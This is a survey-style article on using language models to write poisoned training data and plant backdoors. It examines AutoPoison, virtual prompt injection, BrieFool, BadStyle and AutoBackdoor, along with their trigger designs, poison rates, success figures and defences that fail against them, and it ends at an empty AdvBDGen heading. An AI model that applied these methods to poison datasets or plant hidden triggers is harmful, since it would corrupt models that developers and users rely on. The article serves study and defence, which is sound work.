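# Language models as automated generators of poisoned training data

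## Poisoned training data and the part a language model plays in making it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it learns most of its behavior from the examples in its training data. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The practice is older than chatbots. According to *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a paper on auditing models for tampering, early attacks on image classifiers lowered their accuracy, made them mislabel chosen pictures, or trained them to react to a planted pattern. To poison a text model, people used to write the bad examples themselves or write a crude rule for making them. Since 2023 researchers have been using language models, called poison generators in this role, to write or rewrite the examples.

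### The stages of training and who can reach them

In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text, mostly web pages that software collects automatically. Anyone who can publish on the public web therefore has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that some datasets consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change the content there.

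Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often poisoned text could enter training data through the comment sections of web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments with poisoned text in stored copies of the pages, so that nothing went live, and ran the copies through the kind of software that prepares training sets. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and later filters kept 5.5% of those. Together, these shares imply that poisoned comments would survive on about 0.13% of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus. The 3.4% figure overstates the attacker's access, because it includes every page with comments and not all platforms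 let strangers post. Advertisements did not work as a route, because their text does not appear in the extracted pages.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with good answers. It turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, or fits an assistant to a particular task. About ten thousand examples can be enough, so each one influences the model more than a web page does in pretraining. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported successful attacks with as few as a hundred correctly labelled poisoned examples, against models whose data came from users, crowdworkers and the web. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also identifies crowdsourcing and open-source communities as the route by which poisoned examples enter the data.

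Not every developer is exposed like this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume a company that keeps its later training data private and clean, so an attacker can only poison the pretraining data. Each situation probably applies to some developers. A fine-tuning API is a third case, in which customers supply the whole dataset used to train a company's model further. Poisoning can also happen without an attacker. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) includes the case of a company that trains a model to edit news articles and carelessly selects training articles that lean to one political side.

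Training on feedback usually comes last. People mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Some methods first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the marks; others learn from the marked answers directly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, note that providers collect these marks from ordinary users as well as from paid annotators. In their simulations, one user who could only write prompts and vote on the replies could get false claims into a model.

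Feedback is still an awkward channel for an attacker. It affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than other training signals do, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) supports this. With one in ten preference pairs poisoned, both models tested learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but that preference carried over only partially to their replies to new prompts.

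### Terms and measures

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list text triggers ranging from single words and sentences to whole writing styles. Hu and colleagues also distinguish rare strings from ordinary ones, which matters for defence. A rare string of characters almost never appears by accident, so the attacker has to plant it where the model will read it. An ordinary string can appear in the victim's own request, in which case the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training.

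Poison can also work without a trigger. For example, a poisoned model might recommend one company's products in all its answers, in which case there is no hidden cue to find. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "data poisoning" only for attacks in which the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model. They call it "model poisoning" when the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

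Clean-label poison consists of examples whose answers look correct and appropriate to a reader. The term comes from classifiers, where the "label" is a category such as "positive review" and a person can check whether it matches the text. Free-form answers have no single right label, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) requires only that a poisoned answer be meaningful, grammatical and responsive to the instruction. An answer can meet this looser standard and still be subtly slanted.

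The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. For $n$ test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(f(x_i)\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on input $x_i$ and $s$ is a scoring rule that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, or something in between when a judge grades the output. Much hides in $s$. Hu and colleagues let their model try each task 32 times and count a success if any one attempt produces the attacker's command. Their largest model reaches 92.7% by that count with an ordinary-string trigger. The rate for a single attempt cannot be higher and may be a good deal lower, so the figure does not belong beside a single-attempt rate from another study.

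The poison count is the number of poisoned training examples, and the poison rate is their share of the training set. A hundred poisoned examples make a rate of 1% in a set of ten thousand and 0.01% in a set of a million. Papers calculate the rate differently. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides by the number of clean examples instead of the total. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same, so its 20% rate means 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones, or about 17% of the total. Graf and colleagues count tokens, the word fragments that models read, rather than documents.

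Another term related to fine-tuning services is jailbreak-tuning, which comes from *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). It means fine-tuning that makes a model more susceptible to a particular jailbreak prompt, which is a prompt meant to get past the model's refusals.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a poisoned dataset the usual way to write the total loss, here close to the notation of Li and colleagues, is

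$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{(\tilde{x},y^\star)\in \hat{D}}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y^\star\big).$$

- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $f_\theta$ for the model with those weights.
- $D$ is the set of clean examples, each an input $x$ with its proper answer $y$.
- $\hat{D}$ is the set of poisoned examples. The input $\tilde{x}$ carries the trigger, if the attack has one, and $y^\star$ is the answer the attacker wants.
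- $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. It is large when the model gives the listed answer a low probability and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches one.
- $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets how heavily poisoned examples weigh against clean ones.

The clean sum rewards the model for behaving normally on normal inputs, and the poisoned sum rewards it for giving the attacker's answer on inputs that contain the trigger. Since the inputs differ, a model can do both, so a backdoor need not visibly reduce its quality. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

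The attacker's control over $\lambda$ depends on who runs the training. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the adversary distributes a finished model and can set $\lambda$ to adjust the strength of the backdoor. An attacker who only slips examples into someone else's dataset can't set $\lambda$. Ordinary training treats all examples alike, so $\lambda=1$, and the attacker's influence depends on how many poisoned examples they add. With $N$ clean and $M$ poisoned examples, dividing the total loss by $N$ gives the average clean loss plus $\lambda M/N$ times the average poisoned loss. Adding 200 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones therefore gives the average poisoned loss a weight of 0.2.

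Some papers state the training loss imprecisely. *BadApex* (2025), for example, adds the average clean loss and the average poisoned loss with equal weight. Taken literally, this formula gives a handful of poisoned examples as much total weight as the entire clean set.

The formula also fits some kinds of poison better than others, because it assumes examples that show an input together with the unwanted answer. Hu and colleagues tried a second design for pretraining, in which ordinary-looking documents only state in prose that a certain cue calls for a certain action. After clean fine-tuning, models trained on these statements acted on them, in most configurations more often than models trained on staged demonstrations. The training loss for these documents is the ordinary next-word loss, which has no term for the behaviour the attacker wants.

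### Poisoned training data and poisoned retrieval

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. An attacker who plants text in those documents can change the answer even though no training takes place. In the notation above, the input $x$ changes but the weights $\theta$ do not. NIST accordingly separates control of the training data from control of the resources that a system reads while running.

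The term "poisoning" is used for attacks on both training data and retrieval databases, which blurs the distinction between them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, covers attacks on retrieval databases under the same heading as training-time backdoors and notes that they need no training. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place data poisoning mainly in pretraining and fine-tuning and discuss corrupted retrieval collections as a separate risk. Separating the two is more useful because the remedies differ. Deleting a planted document from a retrieval database removes its influence on later answers, but deleting a poisoned example after training does not change the model's weights. For pretraining, Graf and colleagues warn that the repair may require training a new model from scratch.

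Some attacks need both poisoned training data and text planted in something the model reads later. In the backdoor of Hu and colleagues, the planted text is a rare string. Their models with clean pretraining never produced the attacker's command when given that string, so the string did not work without the poisoned pretraining data.

### Three jobs for a language model

A language model's most direct role is to write the answers. The attacker keeps genuine instructions and has the model write new replies that show the unwanted behaviour, as in AutoPoison, the pipeline from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. Otherwise, a person would have to write up to several thousand replies, all on topic and showing the same behaviour. A model can also write feedback data. In an interpretability experiment, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a small commercial model wrote both the preferred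 and the rejected answer for about 5% of the prompts in a preference dataset, to instil traits such as cheerfulness. For one trait, flattery, the researchers did not change the data because the standard dataset already produced it.

The generator saves labour most obviously in pretraining, where it writes entire documents. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list 20 technical domains with 500 topics each, and combined the topics with up to 50 document styles, which allows half a million different pairings. Their highest poison rate, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, amounts to 100 million tokens, more than anyone would write by hand.

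A generator can instead rewrite the inputs, keeping their meaning roughly the same while adding a trigger such as a style of writing. Before prompted models could do this, an attacker had to collect texts in the desired style and train a special paraphrasing model on them. You et al. replaced both steps with a request to an off-the-shelf model and tested 14 styles, compared with five for the earlier method. A person still has to choose the style and the target label, and perhaps check the results. *BadApex* automates part of this remaining work by refining the rewriting instructions through an optimisation loop.

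In its broadest role, a language model runs the whole process as an agent, working through several steps and acting on its own intermediate results. In AutoBackdoor, by Li and colleagues, the agent proposes a trigger, writes the poisoned examples, reviews and revises them, and starts the fine-tuning. The process is not quite "fully automated", because a person still specifies the topic, the type of trigger and the target behaviour. For the commercial models in the study, the researchers also uploaded the data themselves.

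### What the comparison has to show

A person can do all of these jobs, but slowly. The evidence therefore needs to show whether automation makes poison stronger, harder to notice, cheaper or more varied than poison made by hand. An attack can improve in one of these ways and not in the others.

A fair test of whether language models make stronger poison than people do keeps the target behaviour, the victim model and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changes only who made the examples. Few studies include a human writer for comparison. The "hand-crafted" baseline for AutoPoison either inserted a fixed phrase at random into existing answers or repeated one stock refusal for every instruction. Beating that baseline shows that fluent poison works better than clumsy poison, but not how AutoPoison would compare with a careful human writer.

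Poisoned text that scores well on automatic measures of subtlety can still be easy for people to spot. You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, asked human annotators to identify poisoned film reviews and compared the results with ParaScore, an automatic measure of paraphrase quality that researchers use as a proxy for subtlety. An old attack that inserts an irrelevant sentence into the review had the best ParaScore of the four attacks compared, 0.939, but the lowest invisibility rate among annotators, 22%. Their own method, in which a language model rewrites the review with a single stylistic quirk, had a lower ParaScore, 0.906, but an invisibility rate of 64%. Claims of stealth based only on automatic scores therefore deserve some suspicion, including those of Li and colleagues, whose stealth scores come from another language model, GPT-4, acting as judge.

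AutoBackdoor takes about 21 minutes per attack and costs roughly two cents in model fees and thirty cents in computing. The study doesn't report how many hours a person would need to do the same job. Covering many topics and styles does little to show whether variety makes poisoned data more effective. A more useful experiment would hold the number of poisoned examples constant, vary only how much they differ from one another, and measure whether greater variety spreads the behaviour to more situations or helps the examples get past a filter that catches uniform ones.

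## Experiments in which a language model writes the poison

### AutoPoison and virtual prompt injection

AutoPoison (June 2023) is one of the earliest systems that use a language model to write poisoned training answers for a chatbot. The attacker takes an innocent instruction from an existing training set, adds a request to show some target behaviour, and sends both to GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI. The attacker then puts the reply in the training set with the original instruction, leaving out the added request. Anyone who checks the finished example sees an ordinary question and a fluent answer that mentions, for example, a burger chain.

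The experiments in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* used poisoned data to train models to work a brand name into unrelated answers or to refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. The main targets were three models from Meta's open OPT family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Poison made up 1% to 10% of the 52,000 training examples, and the attacker controlled nothing else. Brand mentions rose with the poison rate, and the larger OPT models learned to do this more readily. Llama-2-7B, a newer model, was more resistant at rates up to 5%. An open model with 13 billion parameters wrote poison about as effective as GPT-3.5-turbo's, so the generator didn't have to be especially capable.

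AutoPoison outperformed handmade poison on both behaviours, but its advantage on refusals was partly built into the scoring rule. Only refusals that gave a reason counted as successes. The stock refusal in the handmade poison gave none, so adding more of it taught the model to produce refusals that did not count. Results on text quality were mixed. For the brand-name attack, AutoPoison's answers had a lower perplexity than the handmade ones (4.86 against 7.38, with 3.90 for clean answers), which means a language model could predict them more easily, a sign of more fluent text. But the handmade answers scored higher on coherence with the instruction (0.58 against 0.51), because inserting one phrase leaves the rest of a good answer intact.

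A month later, *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) limited the behaviour to a chosen topic. The poisoned model acts as if every request about that topic came with an extra instruction, for example to be subtly negative about a politician. ChatGPT wrote questions on the topic, and an older OpenAI model answered them with the extra instruction included in the prompt. The researchers then deleted the instruction and added the questions and answers to the training data of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama. They assumed that the attacker had no control over the training itself.

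With 520 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%. It rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. The researchers suspect that opinions on a newer subject are easier to override because the model has read less about it. For Biden, 52 examples were enough to make 40% of answers negative, and 26 examples made 26% negative. Poisoning more than 1% of the training set did not increase the effect, probably because some test questions ask for plain facts or a person's achievements, which leaves no natural room for criticism.

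Yan and colleagues also ran AutoPoison at the same 1% rate, and it reached only 10.5% on Biden. Language models wrote the poisoned answers in both cases, but AutoPoison attached its slant to randomly chosen instructions, while virtual prompt injection used only questions about the target. For a topical slant, then, the choice of questions mattered much more than the fluency of the answers, and a person could make that choice as easily as a model. It was harder to teach the model a less natural behaviour, inserting a fixed, harmless line into Python code. This took a poison rate of at least 0.5%, and at 1% it worked 39.6% of the time.

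The biased answers were also lower in quality. GPT-4 scored the poisoned model's answers to questions about Biden at 5.3 out of ten, down from 7.3. Defenders could therefore use low quality as a sign of poisoning. When the researchers had ChatGPT rate every training example and dropped the poor ones, they removed most of the poison in most settings, and for several targets the slant fell to about the level of a clean model. The filter worked less well against praise for Biden and against either slant on abortion. Asking the trained model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its slant.

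### Disguising the trigger

A second line of work uses a language model to make the trigger look natural. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase reviews and news items, and the faint traces of machine rewriting served as the trigger for a text classifier. The poison was not clean-label, because they also switched the labels of the rewritten texts, which made up about 15% of the training set.

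The attack, which rewrites text with generative models, succeeded 97.35% of the time on average over five datasets. Inserting rare words by hand succeeded at or very near 100% of the time on the same type of classifier. After three more rounds of training on clean data, the machine-written trigger still worked 56% of the time on a dataset of short sentences, while the inserted words still worked every time. On longer restaurant and business reviews the gap was small, 96.5% against 99.9%. The machine-written texts were more fluent than those from two older paraphrasing attacks, with an average perplexity more than 100 points lower.

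Natural poison survives some defences better than clumsy poison does, and others worse. You et al. tested several defences on news classification. CUBE, which looks for unusual clusters in the training data, cut the success rate of one machine-written slang style from 99.6% to 14.2% but barely reduced that of an attack that inserts a fixed, irrelevant sentence. Their own defence, REACT, was more effective against the inserted sentence, cutting its success rate to 15.0% while leaving the slang style at 30.7%.

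#### BrieFool

*Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents BrieFool, an attack whose trigger users supply without knowing it. The trigger is a condition on the form of the answer, such as a limit on its length. Under that condition, the poisoned model either complies with harmful requests or performs badly at a task such as step-by-step reasoning. Since people word such conditions in many ways, the attacker collects a wide variety of wordings and selects those that differ most from one another. A version of GPT-3.5-turbo that the researchers fine-tuned to cooperate writes the poisoned answers, and a scoring step keeps the ones that best fit the instructions they answer.

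The attacker fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 2,000 examples each, and could only add data. At a poison rate of 1%, roughly 20 examples, the models complied with 38% to 60% of harmful requests under the target condition. At 3% the range was 75% to 92%, and at 10% it was 92% to 96%. Without the condition, compliance stayed below 4% at poison rates up to 5%. A short round of repair training on ten ordinary and ten safety examples reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo from 94.3% to 76.8%.

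The two rival backdoor methods never exceeded 57.2%, but each had learned one fixed trigger, and He and colleagues tested all the methods on many different wordings of the condition. The result supports varied triggers over fixed ones, but it doesn't show that a language model has to write them, because a patient person could also write a varied list. The poison for the harmful-compliance attack is also easy to recognise, since it pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, but none of the defences in the study screened the training data for such content.

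#### BadStyle

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, again used writing style as the trigger, this time for chatbots. Their system, BadStyle, has Llama-3.1-8B rewrite ordinary requests in one of six styles, such as legal or poetic prose. When a request arrives in the chosen style, the victim model is meant to answer normally but add a sentence directing the reader to a website. The training experiments used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as victims, with a poison rate of 20%.

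BadStyle's attacker has far more control than AutoPoison's. The attacker trains the model, releases it, and later sends it text in the trigger style. Control over training matters because the added sentence is short. If the normal reply $y$ has $m$ tokens and the added sentence $t$ has $L$ tokens, the ordinary training loss treats all $m+L$ tokens alike, and the added sentence supplies only the fraction

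$$\frac{L}{m+L}$$

of its terms. For a ten-token sentence after a 190-token reply, that is 5%. BadStyle therefore adds a term to the loss that covers the attacker's sentence alone,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{force}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}-\log P\big(t_l \mid \hat{x},\,y,\,t_{<l}\big),$$

averaged over the poisoned requests $\hat{x}$. It is small when the model, having given its normal reply, is likely to continue with each token $t_l$ of the sentence. Another term penalises the sentence after clean requests. Someone who merely slips examples into another party's dataset can add neither term.

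Wei and colleagues report results with and without the extra terms. For an attacker who does not control training, the relevant columns are those for poisoned data alone.

| Victim | Inserted word, data alone | Inserted sentence, data alone | Six styles, data alone | Six styles, extra loss terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 99.5% | 58.0–92.0% | 85.5–99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 74.5% | 1.5–50.5% | 63.0–96.0% |
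| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 67.0% | 64.0–87.5% | 73.0–99.0% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 95.0% | 85.0% | 65.0–92.5% | 82.5–97.0% |

When attackers could only supply data, a single nonsense word outperformed every machine-written style on all four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, five of the six styles barely worked. The high success rates that the study emphasises are therefore weak evidence about attackers with no other access. The general paraphrasing method from *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* did even worse on these chatbots, with success rates of 6.5% to 54%, although it had worked well on classifiers.

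The styles did avoid notice better than the inserted words. ONION, a tool that looks for out-of-place words, flagged 78.5% to 83% of the requests with an inserted word and at most 11% of those in any of the six styles. That advantage disappeared when the defender examined the model instead of the requests. BAIT, a scanner that searches a finished model for suspiciously fixed outputs, recovered the attacker's sentence from 82.5% to 97.5% of the style-triggered models, compared with 80% of the word-triggered ones. A simple change to the training data later reduced BAIT's detection rate across both handmade and machine-written triggers from 91% to 32%.

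### How AutoBackdoor works

In the systems described so far, people chose the triggers, or at least the kind of trigger, and managed the steps in between. AutoBackdoor, by Li and colleagues, gives most of this work to an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent finds a trigger, constructs the poisoned examples, and then fine-tunes the victim model, choosing settings such as the number of passes through the data. The requests it writes must contain the trigger but must not mention the target.

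In the second stage, the agent or another copy of it reviews each example. It checks whether the trigger fits naturally in the request and whether the answer includes the target while still responding to what the user asked. The example then passes, goes back for revision or is discarded, with a limit of three rounds. Writing and reviewing 100 poisoned examples took about 12 minutes, or seven seconds per example.

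The study has three main test scenarios. In the first, the model is meant to recommend a particular burger chain whenever a request contains an everyday phrase for that kind of restaurant. In the second, it is meant to say that the same chain is a leading AI company when a request is about AI companies. In the third, it is meant to recommend accepting a scientific paper if the paper contains a specific flattering sentence, regardless of the paper's quality.

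For the first two scenarios, the researchers mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned three open models. They compared AutoBackdoor with four handmade methods, all of which add an odd word or an irrelevant phrase to the request. The table gives AutoBackdoor's attack success rate, with the lowest and highest rates among the handmade methods in brackets.

| Scenario and victim | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
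|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% (52.1–60.3) | 66.1% (58.5–78.5) | 89.0% (76.7–98.3) | 96.3% (94.7–98.7) |
| Recommendation, Mistral-7B | 46.3% (36.0–50.0) | 74.1% (70.5–94.9) | 92.8% (86.4–98.5) | 94.2% (94.1–100) |
| Recommendation, Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.8% (30.1–37.0) | 62.8% (60.2–73.0) | 82.5% (76.2–92.3) | 94.7% (88.6–94.9) |
| False claim, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% (35.3–40.9) | 90.2% (92.2–98.1) | 95.3% (97.1–100) | 98.3% (98.2–100) |
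| False claim, Mistral-7B | 60.8% (41.2–84.3) | 100% (86.3–94.1) | 100% (96.1–100) | 100% (97.5–100) |
| False claim, Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.1% (12.9–68.6) | 23.3% (25.7–62.8) | 43.7% (46.9–88.2) | 63.1% (68.8–90.2) |

The recommendation figures need a correction, because a clean model often names a famous burger chain anyway. In a separate test, clean Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33.4% of its answers to requests with the trigger. If $s$ is the measured success rate and $b$ the rate for a clean model, and if poisoning never removes a mention that would have occurred anyway, then the share of the remaining answers that the poison changed is

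$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

For Llama with 200 poisoned examples, this gives about 94%, still a very strong effect. With ten examples, it gives 41% instead of the reported 61%. Qwen's 30.8% with ten examples is no higher than clean Llama's rate, so the poisoning may have had no effect on Qwen.

Paper reviewing was harder to attack. Li and colleagues collected 2,247 papers with reviews from a machine-learning conference and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Poison mixed into this first round of training had little effect. When they trained the model on clean data first and added the poison in a second round, the flattering sentence worked 8% of the time at a poison rate of 10%, and 56% at a rate of 50%, though few attackers could hope to supply half of someone else's training data. The researchers suggest that the length of a scientific paper dilutes the trigger.

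The attack also worked on commercial models that the researchers could train only by supplying data. On GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 47% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 98% of the time with 100. The 47% figure is hard to interpret without a clean baseline.

### Machine-made against handmade poison

In the AutoBackdoor study, the best handmade backdoors usually succeeded more often than AutoBackdoor's, although the introduction describes AutoBackdoor's as more effective. With 200 poisoned examples on Llama-3.1-8B, AutoBackdoor's recommendation attack succeeded 96.34% of the time, compared with 96.89% for a handmade method that places a fixed phrase before each request and 98.72% for one that adds a nonsense word in a fixed position. Over the 24 combinations of scenario, model and poison count, AutoBackdoor had the highest rate outright in two and shared it in two more. In the false-claim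 scenario on Qwen, it had the lowest rate at every count from 50 upwards. At 100 examples its rate was 43.73%, below the 46.86% and 48.67% of two handmade methods that the study's discussion describes it as beating.

Small differences between the methods mean little in any case. The test set had 50 prompts, and for a success rate near 96% the standard error on 50 prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96\times 0.04}{50}}\approx 0.028,$$

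or 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between 96.34% and 98.72%. A single run on 50 prompts can also produce only multiples of 2%. The published figures must therefore average several runs or come from some other number of prompts, and the study doesn't explain which. The safest reading is that AutoBackdoor is about as strong as the handmade methods on two of the models, and somewhat weaker on Qwen for the false claim.

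AutoBackdoor's main advantage is naturalness. In the same 200-example comparison, it scored 5.00 out of 5 for stealth, against 3.16 for the fixed phrase and 2.00 for the nonsense word. GPT-4, the judge, was told to look for odd words, awkward grammar, irrelevance to the topic and strange placement. This favours AutoBackdoor, because its own review step uses a language model to polish the examples against nearly the same checklist. That model also comes from the same company as GPT-4.

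The researchers did not run the system without the review step, so how much that step raised the score is unclear. The effect may have been small, because a question about restaurants that contains an everyday phrase for a kind of restaurant would satisfy GPT-4's checklist whoever wrote it. The score was 5.00 for every model and poison count in the first two scenarios, so it can't distinguish better versions of the attack from worse ones.

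GPT-4 also saw only the request. A person checking training data would see the answer as well, and an answer that calls a burger chain a leading AI company is not subtle. The same limitation affects the detection test, in which GPT-4 flagged nearly all requests with a nonsense word, 40% to 70% of those from the subtler handmade methods, and 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. These requests contain nothing wrong in themselves. A low detection rate is what a good judge of requests ought to produce, and it leaves open how well the same judge would do with the whole example. (In Phantom Transfer, an attack of a different kind, the answers look innocent too.)

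The handmade methods were also weak baselines. They follow *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark that collects backdoor attacks under standard settings. Its version of virtual prompt injection puts the same irrelevant phrase at the start of every poisoned instruction. In Yan and colleagues' original, the topic itself was the trigger, and language models had written the questions and answers. The "handmade" version is therefore a cruder form of a method that was already largely automatic. GPT-4 would probably have rated the original's text as natural as AutoBackdoor's. The scores compare a topical trigger with an inserted one, and a person can think of a topical trigger in a few seconds.

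### What the removal methods left behind

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B after poisoning it with 200 examples. They tested four methods:

- further fine-tuning on 200 clean examples;
- pruning, which sets half of the model's weights to zero, choosing those that seem least important;
- CleanGen, which compares the model's word choices with those of a second, trusted model and replaces words that the suspect model favours far too strongly;
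- CROW, which fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that triggers cause sudden jumps.

The table shows the attack success rates that remained, again with the range for the four handmade methods in brackets.

| Scenario | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 96.3% (94.7–98.7) | 73.5% (70.5–78.7) | 71.4% (65.7–74.8) | 75.5% (67.4–73.5) | 89.8% (72.3–85.6) |
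| False claim | 98.3% (98.2–100) | 68.8% (74.1–79.0) | 78.5% (73.1–89.2) | 90.2% (70.6–96.1) | 93.1% (64.3–84.3) |

No method came close to removing any of the backdoors. AutoBackdoor was the hardest to remove with CROW in both scenarios, and with CleanGen in the recommendation scenario. Fine-tuning and pruning worked about as well on it as on the handmade attacks, except that in the false-claim scenario fine-tuning worked better on it than on any of them. The researchers propose that natural triggers and answers cause no sudden change inside the model, which would explain the result for CROW.

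CleanGen may have failed in the recommendation scenario for a simpler reason. A trusted model often names the famous chain too, which leaves few suspicious words to replace. That can't be the reason in the false-claim scenario, where a trusted model would rarely name a burger chain among AI companies and CleanGen still left 90.2%. Because the clean model also recommends the chain, a perfect defence would lower the rate in the recommendation row only to about 33%, so the remaining 71% to 90% overstates how much of the backdoor survived.

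Other evidence suggests that backdoors can be removed, at least under different conditions. In the paper-reviewing scenario, further training on new clean reviews reduced the success rate from as much as 56% to 0%. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than a thousand evaluations of backdoors that slant a model's opinions, including virtual prompt injection with the topic as its trigger. They gave the attacker full control of training and allowed much higher poison rates. CROW and CleanGen could both mitigate the backdoors, but with either a substantial loss of general ability or a lot of extra computing. These results don't directly contradict those of the AutoBackdoor study, which counted mentions of a name rather than measuring slant in opinions, but they make it hard to conclude that agent-written backdoors resist removal in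 general.

### The case for a red-teaming tool

Li and colleagues present AutoBackdoor as a tool for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They argue that existing tests of defences use odd words and fixed answers that no serious attacker would choose, and that a defence can do well on these tests but fail on natural triggers. An automatic system can supply new test cases with little effort. For example, AutoBackdoor produced five pairs of everyday phrases and brands, and each backdoor succeeded more than 91% of the time, compared with 26% to 36% for a clean model.

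This argument is reasonable, and the GPT-4 detection test supports part of it. A defender who had checked only the nonsense-word attacks would have believed that the detector caught almost everything. The researchers also ran their experiments in isolation and plan to remove sensitive triggers and model weights from what they release. These safeguards offer limited protection, because the paper prints the instructions given to the agent and everyday phrases can't usefully be kept secret. AutoBackdoor would also be a harder test for defenders if its examples had to get past a detector that adapts to them, as in AdvBDGen, which trains a generator against other models.

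### What a fair comparison with people would need

A fair comparison has to include human writers and separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the trigger type. A group of people and a language model would each write two sets of poison, one with an inserted phrase and one with a natural topic. If the natural-topic examples look equally innocent whether people or the model wrote them, the gain in stealth comes from the topic rather than the model. The people should also get the same chance to revise as the model, since AutoBackdoor's examples went through up to three rounds of review while the handmade ones followed a fixed rule.

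People who do not know where the examples came from should judge their stealth, reading each request together with its answer in a set that also contains clean data. Without clean examples, a judge who flags everything would look like a perfect detector. An automatic detector could serve as a second judge if the generator has not revised its work against similar criteria. Yan and colleagues give one reason to use both kinds of judge. When they read their poisoned model's replies, they found the bias hard to spot without consulting outside sources, but an automatic quality check removed most of the poison from the training data.

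The tests of strength need a clean baseline, repeated training runs and many more prompts. To distinguish a true success rate of 96.3% from one of 98.7% with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), a study needs a sample for each method of about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 660,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. That is 13 times as many prompts as AutoBackdoor's test set had. A study could also use fewer poisoned examples, so that neither method is close to 100% and a difference has room to appear.

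Finally, the comparison should fix the number of examples in one experiment and the working time in another. No evidence so far suggests that a machine would write stronger poison than a person given the same number of examples, but it would clearly write faster. If a person needed five minutes per example, which is only a guess, 100 examples would take more than eight hours, against AutoBackdoor's 12 minutes. How much this speed helps an attacker depends on whether the attack needs more examples than one person could write in a day, and virtual prompt injection shifted a model's opinions with 52.

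## Experiments that train attacker and defender models against each other

AutoBackdoor's agent revises its examples against a fixed checklist, whereas in adversarial training the defender learns too. An attacker model proposes an attack on a defender model, and a scorer records whether it worked. Training then makes the defender less vulnerable to the attacks that succeeded and the attacker more likely to write attacks that still succeed. Most of these experiments study attacks on a finished model through the text it reads during use. The main example involving poisoned training data is AdvBDGen.

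### AdvBDGen

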